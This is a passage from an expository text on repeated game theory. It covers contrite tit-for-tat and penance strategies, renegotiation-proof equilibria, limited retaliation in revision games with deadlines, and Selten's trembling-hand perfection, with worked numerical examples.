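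|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's move | C | C | **D** | C | C | C |
| Bob's move | C | C | C | D | C | C |
| Ann's standing afterwards | good | good | bad | good | good | good |
| Bob's standing afterwards | good | good | good | good | good | good |

The moves first differ from those of tit-for-tat in round 5, when contrite Ann doesn't defect in response to Bob's defection, because his was justified.

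The one-shot deviation principle gives two conditions. When both players are in good standing, Ann can defect once for 5 points and then do penance for 0 in the next round. Compared with cooperating throughout, she gains T − R = 2 now and loses R − S = 3 next round, so cooperating is at least as good when δ ≥ 2/3. The same comparison applies when both are in bad standing, because both then cooperate.

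Now suppose only Ann is in bad standing. She can cooperate, earn 0 and return to mutual cooperation, or she can defect, earn 1 and face the same penance a round later. Putting it off earns her P − S = 1 more now but 3 less in the next round, so she accepts the penance when δ ≥ 1/3. Bob earns 5 by punishing and 3 by forgiving, and play from the next round on is the same either way, so he punishes at any δ, unlike the victim under ordinary tit-for-tat.

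At δ = 0.9, Ann's penance and the play that follows are worth 27 points to her and 32 to Bob. Immediate cooperation would give each of them 30, so Bob would refuse to skip the penance. Contrite tit-for-tat is therefore weakly renegotiation-proof whenever it is an equilibrium. It also meets a stronger standard, because no feasible pattern of play would give both players more than they get from the penance onward.

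#### What a longer penance changes

Players lose much less from each tremble when only the deviator is punished than under mutual punishment. They average 2.5 points each instead of 3 in both the round of the tremble and the round of penance, so each loses 1 point in total. If two rounds of mutual defection follow the tremble instead, they lose an average of 4.5 points each. At ε = 0.01, two contrite players average about 2.98 points a round, compared with 2.91 under mutual punishment.

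One round of penance requires more patience than two rounds of mutual defection, but a second round of penance removes this disadvantage. Deterrence alone then requires only δ ≥ 0.457, but the offender must also be willing to start the penance, which requires more patience. An offender who defects forever can secure 1 point in every round, while two rounds at 0 followed by cooperation are worth a discounted average of 3δ² a round. The offender therefore accepts the penance only when δ ≥ 0.577.

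| Punishment | Smallest δ that sustains cooperation | Average payoff at ε = 0.01 | Would both players rather skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect for two rounds | 0.618 | 2.91 | Yes |
| Both defect for ever | 0.500 | 1.03 | Yes |
| Offender does penance for one round | 0.667 | 2.98 | No |
| Offender does penance for two rounds | 0.577 | 2.97 | No |

Penances of random length can close the remaining gap to 0.5. Farrell and Maskin report Van Damme's finding that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is renegotiation-proof at exactly the discount factors at which it is subgame perfect.

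Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022), in *It's Payback Time*, study Payback, a three-state strategy that makes the same moves as contrite tit-for-tat after every history. They compare it with grim trigger and tit-for-tat in donation games. With a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4, a continuation probability of 0.875 and no errors, two players can expect 48 points in total with any of the three strategies. If each player errs in one round out of 16, Payback players can expect 42.9 points, tit-for-tat players 35.2 and grim-trigger players 25.7.

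Trembles also weaken the incentives to cooperate, but less so under Payback. With a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5 and trembles in one round out of eight, Payback is an equilibrium at any δ of at least 0.85, while grim trigger needs a δ of at least 0.91. Bigoni and colleagues prove that Payback requires less patience than grim trigger in every donation game with errors. But grim trigger still requires less patience in some other prisoner's dilemmas, such as one with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and rare trembles.

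### Outside the prisoner's dilemma

Farrell and Maskin also give a general way to choose punishments for an agreement that pays two players v₁ and v₂ a round on average. Player 1's punishment is a pair of moves at which player 2 earns at least v₂, while player 1 earns less than v₁ even with the best reply to player 2's move. If such a pair exists for each player, the agreement is weakly renegotiation-proof for δ close enough to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pair in which the offender cooperates and the victim defects always works, because the victim earns 5 and the offender's best reply to defection earns 1, which is less than 3.

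Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a faulty step in the proof and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. The result for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still holds, because we can check the continuation payoffs of a penance directly, as above.

Firms that collude can also use penance instead of a price war. In Farrell and Maskin's example, production costs nothing and the price is 2 minus total output, so a cartel can earn a profit of 1 per period, which two firms might split equally. If one cheats, it can shut down for a while as the other produces the cartel's whole output and takes all the profit. An offender that kept producing then could earn at most 1/4, less than its usual 1/2. Bigoni and colleagues point to evidence that real cartels punish in this lopsided way.

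Punishing one player while rewarding the other is harder in some games. If the two firms compete on price, an offender can slightly undercut the firm that is supposed to profit from the punishment. Farrell and Maskin find that a cartel can then share the full profit only if each firm gets at least about 32 percent of it. In a variant of stone-paper-scissors where both players lose if they make the same choice, renegotiation rules out all payoffs except those of the one-round equilibrium. Such games are exceptions, since *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) shows that in almost every finite two-player game, patient players have an efficient equilibrium that is weakly renegotiation-proof.

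### Contrition against other strategies

Two contrite players do well together, but a strategy in a mixed population meets partners who follow other rules. In the 1980s Robert Axelrod ran two influential tournaments between computer programs playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat won both, in games without trembles. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the second.

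Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used tournaments and simulated populations to compare three remedies for trembles: generous tit-for-tat, which lets some defections go unpunished; contrite tit-for-tat; and win-stay lose-shift. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against opponents not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation, and win-stay lose-shift was not robust.

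Generosity has an advantage against opponents whose strategies are not adapted to mistakes, because contrition only repairs the player's own mistakes. If Ann is contrite and defects by mistake against a tit-for-tat player, she accepts one retaliation and both return to cooperation. If the tit-for-tat player defects by mistake, Ann retaliates, and the other player retaliates in turn because tit-for-tat does not treat justified defections differently. A generous player will eventually end this cycle of retaliation, whoever started it.

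Boerlijst and colleagues tested contrition in simulations of evolving populations. Each strategy consisted of eight probabilities of cooperating, one for each combination of moves and standings, and new strategies appeared at random. Populations began with everyone defecting, players trembled with probability 0.001, and payoffs were not discounted. With a temptation payoff of 5.5 and the other payoffs as in the running example, 79 of 100 runs ended in contrite tit-for-tat or close variants of it. The other 21 ended in Remorse or its variants. A Remorse player cooperates only when in bad standing or after mutual cooperation, so two Remorse players both defect for one round after the penance.

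With a temptation payoff of 3.5, contrite strategies took over in 71 of 100 runs and strategies like win-stay lose-shift in 20. The other nine ended in a wasteful pattern that alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. At the running example's value of 5, contrite strategies were again the most common outcome. The runs favor contrition in one respect, because every strategy, including the newcomers, used the same rules for deciding who was in good standing.

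Mistakes help contrite tit-for-tat resist invaders. Without them, a rare strategy that differs from it only after a defection would earn just as much, because no defection would occur. Boyd (1989) showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that when mistakes are always possible, a strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every history. Both a modified version of tit-for-tat and always-defect meet this condition.

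### Doubts about the other player's payoffs

Penance also helps when players are not quite sure of each other. *Robustness to Incomplete Information in Repeated Games* (Chassang and Takahashi, 2009) examines whether an equilibrium survives a small chance that the payoffs differ from what everyone assumes.

In the leading example, chance draws a number from 1 to L at the start of each round. The payoffs are the usual ones unless the number is L, in which case Ann gains so much from defecting that she will defect whatever happens. Ann sees the number. Bob sees either the number or the number minus one, with equal chances. When L is large, Ann very rarely faces this temptation.

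Suppose Bob sees L − 1. The true number is L − 1 or L, so he thinks there is an even chance that Ann will defect. If that is enough to make him defect, then Ann has a reason to defect when she sees L − 1, since she thinks there is an even chance that Bob saw it too. Bob then has a reason to defect when he sees L − 2, and so on down to 1. Cooperation collapses in every state, even if the temptation is rare. If an even chance is not enough to make Bob defect, he cooperates when he sees L − 1, and defection does not spread to lower numbers.

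Grim trigger can fail this test even where it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. With our payoffs and δ = 0.55, a player who cooperates gets 6.67 points if the other cooperates and 1.22 if the other defects, an average of 3.94. A player who defects gets 6.22 or 2.22 in the same two cases, an average of 4.22. Grim trigger passes only when δ is above 0.6.

Chassang and Takahashi rescale the payoffs to 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, b for exploiting a cooperator, and −c for being exploited. In the running example, subtracting 1 from each payoff and halving gives b = 2 and c = 0.5. If the players have no doubts, grim trigger needs δ/(1 − δ) ≥ b − 1, which is δ ≥ 0.5 in the example. If they have doubts, it needs δ/(1 − δ) > b − 1 + c.

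The term b − 1 is the predatory motive, the gain from defecting against someone who cooperates. The term c is the preemptive motive, the gain from defecting against someone who is about to defect. Grim trigger weakens the predatory motive as much as possible, but it strengthens the preemptive one, because a player who is exploited also suffers the endless punishment that follows.

Suppose two firms in a joint venture become more dependent on each other, so that cheating is less profitable but being cheated does more damage. This makes cooperation easier to sustain if neither firm doubts that the other will cooperate. But if the firms have doubts and the loss from being cheated grows faster than the gain from cheating shrinks, it can make cooperation harder.

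#### Selective punishment

Chassang and Takahashi's selective punishment has four states. In the first, both players cooperate. Each player also has a punishment state, in which that player cooperates while the other defects. In the fourth state, both defect. If only one player deviates from the prescribed move, play goes to that player's punishment state, and if both deviate in the same round, it goes to mutual defection. After each round in which both players carry out a punishment correctly, the punishment continues with probability ρ, and otherwise they return to cooperation.

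Some value of ρ makes this an equilibrium that holds despite the doubts whenever δ/(1 − δ) is greater than both b − 1 and c. With our payoffs, this condition holds for any δ above 0.5. At δ = 0.6, a single round of penance is too weak to deter deviation, but any ρ between 1/6 and 2/3 works.

Rewarding the victim removes the motive to defect preemptively. Under contrite tit-for-tat with δ = 0.9, cooperating against a cooperator is worth 30 points and defecting is worth 29.3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 28.8, because the victim collects 5 points in the next round, and defecting is worth 28. Cooperating is better either way, so a player doesn't have to guess what the other will do. Under grim trigger, cooperating against a defector is worth 9 points and defecting is worth 10.

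Chassang and Takahashi prove that these results hold for all sufficiently small perturbations of the payoffs, provided that any private information about them soon becomes public. They also find that if being exploited lowers a player's payoff so much that no equilibrium could get that player to cooperate while the other defects, permanent defection is the only equilibrium that survives these perturbations. This is true even if grim trigger would sustain cooperation between players who had no doubts about the payoffs.

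The protection is weaker when the doubt concerns the partner's whole strategy instead of one round. A partner who always defects never does penance, so the victim is never rewarded. A contrite player then earns 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, as a grim-trigger player does. A player who thinks there is a 50% chance that the partner always defects therefore needs δ above 0.6 to prefer contrite tit-for-tat to always defecting, the same threshold as for grim trigger. Blonski and Spagnolo, in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, argue on similar grounds that cooperation is often implausible even where it is an equilibrium.

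### Agreeing on who offended

Under mutual punishment, as in win-stay lose-shift or any all-or-none rule, players only need to notice that their moves differed. They don't need to work out whose move was wrong. Penance requires them to agree on which of them is the offender and which is the victim.

Players cannot always tell from the last few moves who is in bad standing. Suppose Ann and Bob have been defecting in turn for a long time, and Ann has just defected. If Ann started the sequence, she is in bad standing and owes a penance. If Bob started it, all of Ann's defections were justified. The recent moves look the same in both cases. Boerlijst and colleagues conclude that no strategy that remembers only a fixed number of past moves can reproduce contrite tit-for-tat. The players have to keep track of the standings from round to round.

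Strategies that punish only the deviator also need a rule for when both players deviate in the same round. Contrite players who both defect in one round both cooperate in the next, so neither is punished. Farrell and Maskin's construction arbitrarily punishes player 2. Under selective punishment, both players defect until one of them cooperates by mistake, which takes about 50 rounds at ε = 0.01. Play therefore recovers quickly from a single mistake but not from two in the same round.

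Win-stay lose-shift and contrite tit-for-tat each correct errors well when both players use the same strategy, but players who follow different conventions can lose this benefit. For example, if Ann uses contrite tit-for-tat, Bob uses win-stay lose-shift, and Bob defects by mistake, they can fail to return to cooperation.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (contrite) | C | D | D | C | D | D |
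| Bob (win-stay lose-shift) | **D** | D | C | D | D | C |

Ann defects until Bob has cooperated once, which she takes as his penance. Bob earns 0 in that round, treats it as a loss, and switches back to defecting. The three rounds then repeat until someone trembles again. Boerlijst and colleagues' formula for rare trembles gives such a pair 2.33 points a round with our payoffs, slightly more than the 2.25 that two tit-for-tat players get. Even two contrite players can get stuck retaliating against each other if one of them misperceives a move, because each then regards the other as the offender.

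## Can players forgive when the game has a deadline?

In the games covered so far, bounded punishment works because there is always a next round. A known last round makes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma unravel. Many interactions do have a known end, such as a stock exchange that opens at a fixed time and executes whatever orders traders have entered by then. *Revision Games* (Kamada and Kandori, 2020) showed that players can sometimes cooperate before such a deadline, as long as they never know whether they will get another chance to change their action. Its players use grim trigger, so a single slip ends cooperation for the rest of the game. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) replaced this with a punishment that lasts for a fixed fraction of the remaining time.

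### One payoff, at the deadline

In a revision game, two players each prepare an action at the start, and only the actions in place at the deadline determine their payoffs. Chances to revise arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per unit of time. At each chance, both players see what the other has prepared and choose again simultaneously.

If t is the time left, the probability that no further chance arrives is e^(−λt). This is 37 percent with 1/λ left and 90 percent with 0.1/λ left. Retaliation is therefore likely after an early defection but unlikely after one just before the deadline.

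Kamada and Kandori (2019), in *Cooperation in Revision Games and Some Applications*, first consider a version with no deadline. Two samurai guard a village that bandits will attack only once, with probability p each night until the attack comes. Each night, each samurai defends or hides. If both defend on the night of the attack, each gets 2 points, and if both hide, each gets 0. A samurai who hides while the other defends gets 3 and leaves the other with −1. Because the attack could come on any night, the samurai face the same incentives as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with discount factor δ(1 − p). The earlier results on bounded punishment therefore apply, and one night of mutual hiding after any deviation deters both players if δ(1 − p) is at least 1/2.

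With a deadline, the threat of retaliation shrinks to nothing as time runs out, so cooperation can last only if the temptation to defect shrinks too. This is possible if players can cooperate by degrees. Suppose each player chooses a level of cooperation between 0 and 1, and player i earns 2a_j − a_i², where a_i is the player's own level and a_j the other's. In a single round, each player's best choice is 0 whatever the other does, but both earn 0 if they both choose 0 and 1 if they both choose 1.

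When both players have prepared the same action a, the deviation gain G(a) is what a player gains by switching to the best reply, and the cooperation gain L(a) is how much more each player earns than in the one-round equilibrium. In this game, G(a) = a² and L(a) = 2a − a². At a = 1, both equal 1. At a = 0.1, the deviation gain is 0.01 and the cooperation gain is 0.19, so even a small chance of losing the other player's cooperation deters deviation.

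### Grim trigger before a deadline

A plan x(t) prescribes the action that both players choose if a revision chance arrives with t left. Under grim trigger, if either player departs from the plan, both choose the one-round equilibrium action, here 0, at every later chance. Following the plan is optimal if, for every t,

G(x(t))e^(−λt) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ L(x(s))λe^(−λs) ds.

The left side is the deviation gain multiplied by the probability that no further chance arrives. On the right, λe^(−λs) is the probability density that the last chance comes with time s left, and L(x(s)) is the deviator's loss if it does.

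The best plan makes the two sides equal until it reaches full cooperation. Differentiating both sides gives

dx/dt = λ(G(x) + L(x))/G′(x).

With payoffs 2a_j − a_i², the numerator is 2λx and the denominator is 2x, so the plan x(t) rises at the constant rate λ as the time left, t, increases. Full cooperation is 1, so x(t) = min(1, λt). Both sides of the constraint equal λ²t²e^(−λt) throughout the last 1/λ of the game.

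The players start at 1 and stay there until the time left is 1/λ. If they get a chance to revise after that, with time t left, they choose λt, which is 0.5 halfway through this final stretch and close to 0 at the end. With probability 1/e, no chance arrives in the final stretch and each player earns 1. Revisions during the stretch add another 1/e to the expected payoff, bringing it to 2/e, or about 74 percent of the payoff from full cooperation.

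This figure doesn't depend on λ. A chapter of Kamada's *Essays in Revision Games* (2012), written with Kandori, shows that more frequent chances only move the decline closer to the deadline, if the game is long enough to start at full cooperation.

The percentage depends on the game. Kamada's chapter describes two fishing boats that must return when the market opens. Each can see the other's catch, and schools of fish arrive every ten minutes on average. The boats hold their catch at the cartel level until about 11 minutes before the market opens, and then add to it if another school arrives. They expect 97 percent of the cartel profit. The one-round equilibrium would give them 89 percent, so grim trigger recovers only 71 percent of the difference between that and the full cartel profit. Nilanjan Roy has studied this kind of duopoly in the laboratory.

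Sellers on a stock exchange can do better. In Kamada and Kandori (2020), *Supplement to "Revision Games"*, sellers submit orders before the market opens, and the order game has an equilibrium in which nobody makes a profit. The threat of reverting to that equilibrium keeps orders at the cartel level until about 0.12/λ of the time before the opening is left, and sellers expect at least 98.7 percent of the cartel profit.

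### Why some games allow no cooperation

The best plan reaches the one-round equilibrium action at the deadline. Working backward from there, the action must move away from that equilibrium toward the best action a*. If f(x) is the speed given by the differential equation, the time needed to reach a* is the integral of 1/f(x) over the actions in between. Kamada and Kandori's finite time condition requires this integral to be finite. Under their assumptions about the payoffs, some grim trigger plan sustains cooperation if and only if the condition holds.

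In the example, f is λ and the climb takes 1/λ. If instead helping costs player i a_i/2 and gives the other player a_i, player i earns a_j − a_i/2. The deviation gain and the cooperation gain are then both a/2, so f(x) = 2λx. The plan now grows in proportion to its own size, so it can never leave zero, and the players cannot cooperate however long the game lasts.

Kamada and Kandori prove that no subgame-perfect equilibrium, however harsh or clever its punishments, supports cooperation if the deviation gain is always at least some fixed fraction of the distance between a player's payoff and the equilibrium payoff. In a short final stretch of the game, retaliation is unlikely, so only payoffs very close to the equilibrium payoff can satisfy the incentive constraint. But if all payoffs in the stretch are that close, the threat of retaliation is weaker still, so the payoffs must be even closer.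 Repeating this step leaves only the equilibrium payoff, and the same argument then applies to the stretch before.

In an infinitely repeated game of price competition, sufficiently patient firms can collude even if their products are identical. In a revision game they cannot, because a tiny price cut wins all the customers and so doubles a firm's profit, however low the price already is. If the products differ, a small cut wins only a few customers, so firms can collude. Kamada and Kandori measure differentiation by the cost of travelling to the more distant seller as a share of what the product is worth to the buyer. When that share is 0.1, firms expect 43 percent of the fully collusive profit, and when it is 0.5 they expect 96 percent.

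The running example, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, also fails. Its players can only cooperate or defect, so they can't cooperate a little and face only a small temptation. Suppose both players will defect at every chance in the last t units of time, and a chance arrives with t + s left. If no further chance arrives, defecting earns at least 1 point more. If more chances do arrive, cooperating now can influence the outcome only if the last one comes within the next s, and payoffs never differ by more than 5 points. So if s is less than about 0.18/λ, defecting is better whatever the other player plans to do. Repeating this step backward from the deadline extends defection to the whole game.

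Kamada proves the general result for any finite set of actions in which each player has a strictly dominant action. It also holds with a continuous range of actions if players need a fixed minimum time to react, because nobody can then respond to a defection in the last moments, and cooperation unravels from there. This seriously limits the theory, since every real trader needs time to react.

Players can sustain cooperation despite a deadline if a small amount of it doesn't lower their payoffs. Suppose players can cooperate up to a small level ε without loss, and in each period a chance to revise actions arises with probability p. Both players choosing 0 and both choosing ε are then equilibria of the one-round game, so players can use the first as a punishment even at the end. In Kamada's example, player i earns 2a_j minus any part of a_i above ε, where a_i is their own action and a_j is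 the other player's. Under the best plan, the action is larger by a factor of (1 + p)/(1 − p) for each additional period left. With p = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, players can sustain an action of 1 with 23 periods left.

### Limited retaliation

A limited retaliation strategy has two parts, a plan x(t) and a number k between 0 and 1. If either player departs from the plan with time t left, both choose the one-round equilibrium action at every chance to act until (1 − k)t is left. They then return to the plan regardless of what happened during the punishment. With k = 1/3, a slip nine minutes before the deadline leads to three minutes of punishment, and both players follow the plan for the last six.

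Hao and colleagues' first theorem states that such a strategy is subgame perfect if and only if, for every t,

G(x(t))e^(−λt) ≤ ∫ L(x(s))λe^(−λs) ds, with s running from (1 − k)t to t.

The left side is the same as under grim trigger. The right side covers only the punishment period, because if the last chance arrives later, both players have already returned to the plan and the deviation has no effect.

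The punishment works like the fixed clock under mutual punishment, except that it lasts for a fraction of the remaining time instead of a set number of rounds. For the same reason as with the fixed clock, nobody gains by departing from it.

The theorem relies on a one-shot deviation principle for revision games. Hao and colleagues prove this principle by stepping back one moment at a time from the last difference between two strategies, but continuous time has no "previous moment". The principle still holds because the probability of more than n further chances to revise goes to zero as n grows. Distant chances therefore matter as little as distant rounds do under discounting, so the usual argument works.

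#### What "robust SPE" means

Hao and colleagues call a pair of limited retaliation strategies that meets the condition a "robust SPE" because players can return to mutual cooperation after a deviation, whether or not it was intentional. This doesn't mean that the strategies remain optimal for players who expect mistakes. That would need a separate proof, because both sides of the theorem's condition are calculated as if everyone will follow the strategy from then on. The theorem also doesn't address whether games with random timing have equilibria that allow for trembles, which Sofia Moroni has studied.

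Even the return to cooperation is uncertain. A player's mistaken action stays in place until the next revision, and the players can go back to the plan only if a revision opportunity arrives after the punishment ends. If the mistake happens with 1/λ left before the deadline and k = 0.33, the probability of this is about 49 percent.

#### Plans in steps

To find plans that meet the condition, Hao and colleagues divide the game into steps that get shorter towards the deadline. Each step lasts a fraction k of the time left when it begins, and the plan sets one action for the whole step. With k = 0.33, each step is 0.67 times as long as the one before.

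A player has the strongest incentive to deviate at the end of a step, because the whole punishment then falls in the next, less cooperative step. If a_n is the action in step n and τ is the length of the next step, the condition there is

G(a_n) ≤ L(a_{n+1})(e^(λτ) − 1).

More cooperation in the next step allows more cooperation in this one, so players can find the best stepwise plan by working backward from the deadline and choosing the highest permitted action in each step.

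The starting point is a problem because, if the final step prescribes any positive action, a player who gets a chance to act in that step's last instant can deviate without risking retaliation. Hao and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to accept an approximate equilibrium, in which a player can gain at most a small amount ε by deviating. With a final action of 0.05, the gain is at most 0.0025.

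The other is to use the grim trigger plan for the last stretch. Their version of its differential equation has G − L where Kamada and Kandori have G + L. The plus sign is correct, because with a minus sign the example's plan, traced back from the deadline, would have a slope of λ(x − 1) and immediately drop below zero. Even with the right sign, the grim trigger plan calls for more cooperation than a punishment lasting only a fraction of the remaining time can support, so punishment in this stretch would have to last until the deadline.

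The example needs neither solution. The steps can keep getting shorter until the deadline, with every step meeting the condition exactly. The action in each late step is then about 2k(1 − k)λ times the time left when the step ends, or about 0.44λ times that time for k = 0.33.

### What forgiveness costs

A shorter punishment deters less, so the players must either cooperate less or end full cooperation earlier. In the example, a player gains 1 by deviating from full cooperation, and no punishment can lower a player's payoff by more than 1 at any moment. Full cooperation with time t left therefore requires e^(λkt) − 1 ≥ 1, or t ≥ ln 2/(λk). For k = 0.33, the minimum t is 2.1/λ, more than twice the 1/λ required under grim trigger.

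The plan also rises more slowly with the time t left before the deadline. If x(t) = mt for small t, the gain from deviating is about m²t² and the expected loss from retaliation is about λm(2k − k²)t². Setting them equal gives m = λ(2k − k²), or about 0.55λ for k = 0.33.

The table compares the best plan in steps with the result of solving the theorem's condition with equality at every moment before full cooperation. Payoffs are shares of the fully cooperative payoff in a long game without mistakes.

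| Fraction of remaining time spent punishing (k) | Slope near the deadline | Time left when full cooperation ends | Payoff, best smooth plan | Payoff, best stepwise plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.55λ | 2.15/λ | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.84λ | 1.28/λ | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 0.85 | 0.98λ | 1.04/λ | 0.73 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 1 (grim trigger) | λ | 1/λ | 0.74 | – |

With smooth plans, a longer punishment always gives a higher payoff if nobody makes mistakes, and most of the gain comes at values of k well below 1. Stepwise plans behave differently because k also sets the length of the steps. When k is 0.85, each step takes up 85 percent of the time left, so the players spend long periods at an action low enough to be safe at the end of the step.

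### The simulations with mistakes

Hao and colleagues simulated the same game with λ = 1 and lengths of up to 50 time units, so the longest games had about 50 revision chances. At each one, players had a 2, 10 or 30 percent probability of departing from their strategy by mistake. They tested punishment fractions of 0.33, 0.6 and 0.85.

The payoff from grim trigger fell steeply as the games got longer, while the payoff from limited retaliation stayed fairly stable. The advantage of limited retaliation grew with the error rate. Of the three fractions, 0.33 did best at every error rate, and higher fractions gave results closer to those of grim trigger. Simulations of two firms choosing quantities, with fractions of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65, showed the same pattern.

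If each player errs independently in 2 percent of revisions, two grim trigger players have only about a 14 percent chance of getting through 50 time units without a mistake, and their expected payoff is about 0.11. Under limited retaliation with k = 0.33, early mistakes don't matter because the players return to the plan well before the game ends, and the expected payoff is roughly 0.45 for any long game. Grim trigger is still better in short games, up to about 13 expected revision chances. Hao and colleagues conclude that a suitable limited retaliation strategy is better as soon as mistakes are possible, but which strategy is better depends on the length of the game as well as the error rate.

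The ranking of the three fractions is weaker evidence for leniency. In the table, the stepwise plan with k = 0.33 already has a higher payoff than the other two when there are no mistakes. Its success in the simulations may therefore come as much from its finer steps as from its forgiveness. Testing smooth plans would separate the two effects.

The simulations also show what players would earn if they kept to the strategy even when they could gain by deviating, so the results do not measure equilibrium play. At least at the end of each step before full cooperation, the best plan sets the gain from deviating equal to the expected loss from retaliation. Future mistakes reduce the value of staying on the plan, because they can trigger a punishment even if nobody deviates on purpose. Any positive error rate therefore gives players a small reason to deviate at those moments. A slightly less cooperative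 plan would remove that reason when mistakes are rare, but with a 30 percent error rate, at least one player errs in about half of all revisions.

#### Agreeing on k

Hao and colleagues fix k in advance and consider deviations from the plan but not from the length of the punishment. For a single player, this gap is smaller than it seems, because returning to the plan early means helping someone who doesn't help back, and returning late is a departure from the plan, which the theorem already covers. The harder problem is that both players must know the same k, and the paper leaves open how they would agree on it. Both would also gain by agreeing to skip a punishment, as with any mutual punishment. With k = 0.33, a slip at the start of a game of 50 time units leads to 16.5 units of punishment, which gives the players plenty of time to reconsider.

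### Matching the punishment to the time left

That punishment is far longer than it needs to be. When the deadline is far away, a punishment of length ln 2/λ (about 0.69/λ) is enough to wipe out the gain from deviating. When the deadline is close, even a punishment that runs to the end is barely enough. A punishment that lasts a fixed fraction of the remaining time is therefore too long early in the game and too short late in it.

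Suppose instead that the players keep the grim trigger plan, x(t) = min(1, λt), and make each punishment only as long as deterrence requires.

- **More than 1.69/λ left:** they punish for 0.69/λ and return to the plan.
- **Between 1/λ and 1.69/λ left:** they punish until some point in the final stretch. After a deviation with 1.1/λ left, for example, they return to the plan with about 0.3/λ left.
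- **Less than 1/λ left:** they punish until the deadline.

The same comparison of gains and losses shows that this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium when players make no mistakes. It supports the same plan as grim trigger, so players get the full 2/e, but it also recovers from any mistake made with more than 1/λ of time left. If players err in 2 percent of revisions and a mistake means choosing 0, the expected payoff is about 0.70 however long the game lasts.

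In this example, then, players can forgive early in the game without cooperating any less. They cannot do so in the last 1/λ units of time, when they expect only one more chance on average. Under the grim trigger plan, the threatened punishment in that period already lasts until the end of the game, and any shorter punishment would force them to cooperate less.

### When the deadline is uncertain

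Some exchanges and auctions close at a random time to prevent last-second manipulation. *Characterizing Agent Behavior in Revision Games with Uncertain Deadline* (Wang and Hao, 2022) extends the revision game model to several possible deadlines with known probabilities. Wang and Hao find that players stop full cooperation sooner when the possible deadlines are spread over a longer period, and they suggest random closing times as a way to limit collusion. They consider only grim trigger, so the effect of an uncertain deadline on bounded punishment remains an open question.

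Wang and Hao also find that players adjust their actions more slowly, which they attribute to a "risk aversion" term in the differential equation. This term appears to come from an error in the weights. If the game might end at an earlier date, the probability that a given revision is the last one before that date depends on the time left until then. Wang and Hao use this probability to weight the gain from deviating, but they base the weight on the loss from punishment on the time left until the latest possible deadline. With consistent weights, the term cancels, and between possible deadlines the plan changes at the same speed as with a fixed deadline.

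Uncertainty about the deadline still reduces cooperation, but in a different way. Suppose the game in the example ends either at time 0 or 1/λ earlier, with equal probability. The players can retaliate after the earlier date only if the game continues, which weakens the threat, so they must lower their action to about 0.52 just before that date. If the game continues, they can return to 1 at the next chance and then follow the usual decline. They first stop cooperating fully 1.48/λ before the latest possible deadline, compared with 1/λ if that deadline were certain.

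A random ending doesn't always have this effect. The samurai never know when the bandits will come, yet they can cooperate fully every night, even though their only choices are to defend or hide. Their chance of another night never shrinks, whereas Wang and Hao's players all face a date by which the game must end.

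## What does it mean for an equilibrium to be robust to trembles?

An equilibrium can be robust to trembles in two senses. The first is recovery, meaning that players return to cooperation after a slip, which is why Hao and colleagues call limited retaliation robust. The second is incentive robustness, meaning that the strategies remain optimal for players who know that they may tremble in any later round. A strategy can have either property without the other. We can check recovery by following one mistake through a table of moves, but checking incentive robustness requires comparing payoffs after every history, with all future mistakes included. Chassang and Takahashi's test also concerns incentives, though it uses doubts about payoffs instead of trembles.

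### Selten's trembling hand

Reinhard Selten gave the standard definition of incentive robustness in his 1975 paper *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. He wrote that he had used the word "perfect" prematurely ten years earlier. He renamed the old concept "subgame perfect" and used "perfect" for a stricter one, which economists now call trembling-hand perfection.

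A perturbed game is a version of a game in which each player must choose every available strategy with at least some tiny probability. An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of perturbed games as these minimum probabilities shrink to zero.

Suppose that the chain store must commit to fighting or sharing at the same moment as its rival decides whether to enter. It is still a Nash equilibrium for the rival to stay away and the store to plan to fight. But if the rival enters by mistake with probability ε, the store earns 10 − 9ε on average if it plans to fight and 10 − 6ε if it plans to share, so sharing is better however small ε is. This equilibrium is therefore not trembling-hand perfect. The equilibrium in which the rival enters and the store shares is trembling-hand perfect, because the rival still earns 4 − 6ε on average from entering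 if the store fights by mistake with probability ε.

Subgame perfection cannot separate these two equilibria, because when both players move simultaneously, the only subgame is the whole game and every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. Selten showed that every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is subgame perfect, but the converse is not true. He also proved that every finite game in which players remember what they knew and did has at least one trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

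The definition requires an equilibrium to be robust to only one pattern of unlikely mistakes (Carbonell-Nicolau, 2011, *The Existence of Perfect Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*). Requiring robustness to every pattern can leave no equilibrium at all. In an example from Wolitzky (2024), *Equilibrium Refinements*, the first player has one move that is always best, and the second player then earns 2 points from either Left or Right. Left is better after one kind of slip by the first player and Right is better after the other, so whatever the second player chooses, some pattern of slips makes it the wrong choice.

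#### Trembles move by move

In a game with several moves, it matters whether players make mistakes in choosing a whole plan or separately at each move. Suppose Ann can stop, which gives both players 2 points, or continue. If she continues, Bob can stop, which gives Ann 0 and himself 1, or continue. If he continues, Ann can cooperate, which gives both players 3, or defect, which gives her 1 and Bob 0. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, both continue and Ann then cooperates.

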